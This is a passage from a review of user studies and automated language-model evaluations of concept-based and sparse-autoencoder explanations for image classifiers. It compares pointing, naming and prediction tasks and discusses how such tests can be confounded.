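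Participants can also succeed by elimination. In a related test, they see images that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then decide which of two new images activates it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, but participants scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for the transformer ViT-B/32, probably because the weakly activating images showed them what to rule out.

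These new baselines reverse the ranking from an earlier comparison, in which ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline, and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own.

### Agreeing on a name

Ghorbani and colleagues also showed 30 people four image segments from one ACE concept and four random segments from the same class, and asked which set was more meaningful. Participants chose the concept's segments 95.6 per cent of the time. They then described the concept in one word. On average, 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym, and 77 per cent used one of the two most common words.

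For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both kinds of name fit the pictures, but if the network responds to faces, someone who calls the concept "person" will wrongly expect it to respond to a person seen from behind.

*ConEx* describes a study with 58 participants that adds a matching task. Participants see a picture with one concept highlighted and choose the best match from five candidate concepts of the same class. The task is relevant to the Naples group's complaint that concepts may not belong to the input, because it measures whether users can connect part of one photograph with examples from others.

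Asking people whether a concept is understandable is simpler, but their answers depend on the instructions. In the user study for *FaCT*, 38 people judged concepts shown with or without a map of the relevant pixels, and nobody saw both versions of the same concept. The researchers first showed them examples of interpretable and uninterpretable concepts. This probably makes the answers more consistent, but it also teaches participants the researchers' standard.

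### Pointing, naming and misplaced confidence

Colin and colleagues designed their 2026 study to avoid the elimination problem. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. Two of the transformers were trained on labelled pictures, and four were foundation models, large networks trained for general use. They chose features that mattered for the predicted label in at least one of 559 pictures.

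Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, heat maps of where it was active, and a synthetic picture made to activate it. Some then clicked on the place in a new picture where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

The score for a click depends on the share of the picture's pixels with lower activation than the clicked one. A click at the average activation scores 0.5. Suppose 60 per cent of the pixels are below the average and a participant clicks on a pixel that beats 90 per cent of them. The score is

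0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.875.

The table gives the pointing scores multiplied by 100. Agreement is the similarity, as calculated by a language model, between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Model | Training | Pointing | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
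| CLIP | foundation model | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | foundation model | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | foundation model | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | foundation model | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest scores for pointing and agreement. The differences in confidence are small, but they show that asking people how well they understand a feature can't replace testing them. These results come from TopK autoencoders, so they don't show how people would do with the more stable archetypal dictionaries for DINOv2.

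Features that were active in a small area were easier to understand. Colin and colleagues measured how concentrated the activity was by applying Hoyer's sparsity formula to the heat maps. Across the six models, this sparsity had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the pointing score. This is the best evidence from participants for the Naples requirement that atoms cover a small area. However, six models can differ in many other ways, which could also explain the correlation.

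The study tested too few models to support its further conclusion that a model's performance is a poor guide to how understandable its features are. The rank correlations between ImageNet accuracy and the three measures of understanding ranged from −0.48 to −0.60. None was statistically significant, but with only six models the study could easily have missed a real trade-off.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

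People who understand a classifier should be able to predict its answers, including its mistakes. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, turned this idea into an experiment:

1. Participants study pictures together with the classifier's answers and an explanation of each answer.
2. They see new pictures without explanations and predict the classifier's answers.
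3. The researchers divide their accuracy by that of a group that studied the same pictures without explanations. They call the result, averaged over sessions, Utility. A value above 1 means that the explanations helped.

The second step leaves out the explanations because they could give the answer away. Participants never see the pictures' true labels, and each person sees only one kind of explanation. A control group gets heat maps of what stands out in the picture, to test whether highlighting improves the results even when it contains no information about the classifier.

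The study tested heat maps on 1,150 people in three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- **Leaves.** The classifier sorted leaves by features that untrained people find hard to see.
- **Foxes.** The classifier had to distinguish red foxes from kit foxes, and half the pictures were ones it had mislabelled.

*CRAFT* later tested concept methods on the same tasks. The table shows the percentage of the classifier's answers that participants predicted correctly, averaged over three sessions. There are two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

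| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Uninformative heat map | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| ACE concepts | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| CRAFT concepts | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| CRAFT concepts with location maps | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

For huskies and wolves, CRAFT with location maps had a Utility of 94.5 / 61.6 = 1.53, compared with 1.34 for Grad-CAM, the best heat map. Concepts alone did only slightly better than Grad-CAM, so the large improvement came from showing participants both what the concept was and where it appeared. Fel and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that heat maps show where the important features are but not what they are.

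The results for heat maps and for no explanation are identical in the 2021 and 2022 papers, so CRAFT compares its participants with groups of about 30 people tested for the 2021 study. This weakens the comparison, because a difference in recruitment could easily explain a gap like 86.1 against 85.0 for leaves, though it is less likely to explain 94.5 against 82.5.

With the foxes, participants who saw concepts did worse than those who saw no explanation, and those who saw ACE concepts did worse than guessing. No heat map clearly helped either. One possible reason is that explanations of wrong answers looked much like explanations of right ones. If the classifier responds to fur and ears in both cases, users can't predict from a list of these parts when the classifier will fail.

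The instructions can also affect the results of a prediction experiment. Those reproduced in *VisionLogic* (2025), for an experiment with a control group, tell participants to study the explanations because "they show what the AI is looking at". This encourages participants to trust the explanations, although the experiment is supposed to test whether they are informative. A misleading explanation might therefore do more harm in the experiment than in ordinary use.

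These experiments also don't show how many features an explanation should include, or whether the Naples group's choice of two to five suits users. The comparison of ACE and CRAFT didn't vary the number of concepts, and Colin and colleagues limited their tasks to two classes to keep the mental effort low.

### Language models as judges

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often use automatic scores. The monosemanticity score measures the similarity among the images that most strongly activate a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared it with people's answers to 1,000 questions about pairs of image sets. People's answers matched the score 93.5 per cent of the time when the two sets' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7 per cent of the time, close to chance, when the scores differed by less than 0.1.

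The score can therefore separate very clear features from very muddled ones, but a small improvement in it wouldn't show that people find the features clearer. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) nevertheless uses it as the primary measure of interpretability for new kinds of autoencoder.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use a language model in place of a participant:

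1. A captioning program divides each picture into 16 patches and describes every patch in words.
2. The language model reads the captions from five pictures that strongly activate a feature, along with the activation of each patch, and writes a description of the feature.
3. Using this description and the captions of ten other pictures, it predicts how active the feature is in each patch.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

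If the actual activations of four patches are 0, 0, 8 and 10, and the language model predicts 0, 2, 6 and 10, the correlation is 0.96. The average correlations for real autoencoders were much lower, between 0.02 and 0.43. Shuffling the captions reduced the correlation to about zero, as it should.

Sixteen people also did the task. The language model's scores for individual pictures correlated with theirs at 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). But the survey covered only two features, "branches" and "water", and the correlation used only 14 pictures. The result suggests that the same pictures are difficult for people and for the language model, but it can't show whether their scores would rank a hundred features in the same order.

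The language model also outscored the people, 0.88 to 0.63 for "water" and 0.66 to 0.51 for "branches". A judge that is better than people at this task may rate a feature as understandable when most users wouldn't understand it.

Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between the new score and the monosemanticity score, or between either score and the usual measures of a dictionary, such as sparsity and reconstruction error. These measures can't all be good substitutes for human understanding, and the survey is too small to show which one is.

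Some researchers avoid written descriptions by giving a language model the intruder test. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) does this for features of a network that processes text. The language model is given four examples that activate a feature and one, the intruder, that doesn't. A poor description can't lower the score, but the language model may still find the intruder for a reason unrelated to the feature.

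### Language models that predict the classifier

Language models can also take the prediction test instead of people. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for text classifiers explained with concepts. The language model read examples and explanations, then predicted the classifier's answers to new texts. Non-negative factorisation, which CRAFT also uses, ranked best overall. One set of experiments covered more than 24,000 combinations of settings, far more than any user study could, and cost about seven dollars. The researchers say the method doesn't replace user studies.

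A year later, some of the same researchers found two faults in the procedure (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*). Language models that saw only the task and the class names, without examples or explanations, still predicted more than 70 per cent of the classifier's answers on several datasets. The classifier had misclassified half of the test texts, so always giving the correct label would have scored 50 per cent. To score 70 per cent, a language model must match at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes, which can happen when the same texts are hard for both models. Adding explanations changed the language models' predictions only slightly.

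Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut but allows another. The researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class 0" and added a deliberately useless explanation whose only concepts were the original class names. The language model could learn from it that Class 0 meant "surgeon", for example, but not how the classifier recognised surgeons. This explanation still outperformed all the real concept methods.

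Both faults could also affect tests with pictures. Someone who knows what a fox looks like will predict many of a fox classifier's answers without any explanation, so a test needs a group without explanations and plenty of pictures the classifier got wrong. The 2021 fox task had both. If an experimenter hides the class names, a dictionary atom that shows a whole shoe will reveal which class is "sneaker", so it could score higher than an atom that shows the part the classifier used.

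### How a recognisable feature can mislead

People tend to put a list of parts together into an object, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that a network may not. They placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture and had the network classify the result. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra, it chose the right class for more than 80 per cent of these pictures, so scattered patches are enough for some classes. A user who reads "striped skin, legs and head" will probably imagine a zebra and assume that the arrangement matters.

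People also find support for what they already believe. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants saw identical heat maps and confidently found evidence in them for contradictory conclusions. Parts probably leave less room for this, but a user can still invent a reason that a part mattered.

An explanation can also highlight a part that people recognise easily but that hides the real cause of the prediction. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) notes that ACE can find a misleading cue only if the segmentation algorithm can isolate it. ACE could find a tag attached to the picture, but not a slight blur over all of it. If a classifier has learned to label blurred pictures "fox", a region-based explanation might highlight the animal's head, where blur removes the most detail. Participants would all recognise the head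 and agree on its name, but they would be wrong about what the classifier had learned.

Users may also find it hard to tell a harmless generalisation from a mistake. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) gives the example of a system that labels a scene dangerous because children are playing football beside a railway track. If the explanation shows pictures of children playing beside a busy road, the system may have learned a sensible general idea of danger, or the track may have had no effect on the label. The user could check by removing the track from the picture and seeing whether the label changes.

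### The evidence for and against parts

The husky and wolf experiment is the strongest evidence that mid-level features explain more than heat maps. Participants predicted the classifier's answers for new pictures without help. Those who had earlier seen CRAFT explanations with location maps were 12 percentage points more accurate than those who had seen the best heat map. The task suited concepts well because the classifier relied on something easy to see and name.

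The fox experiment is the strongest evidence against a general advantage for concepts, since they didn't help users anticipate a classifier's mistakes. ACE also did worse than Grad-CAM on all three tasks, although participants in its own study had recognised its concepts almost perfectly, so recognisable features are evidently not enough to make an explanation useful. Colin and colleagues (2021) also describe an earlier study that used artificial pictures, in which the researchers knew which attributes the classifier relied on. People found those attributes no better with concept-based explanations than with no explanation.

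None of this directly tests the Naples methods, which use regions and pixel atoms. A direct test could use the same classifier and relevance scores for every group and change only the display. One group would see a pixel heat map, another the same scores added up over regions, another the most relevant atoms, and a final group no explanation. If the region group predicted the classifier's mistakes better than the heat-map group, the improvement would be due to grouping pixels into regions, because both displays would use the same scores.
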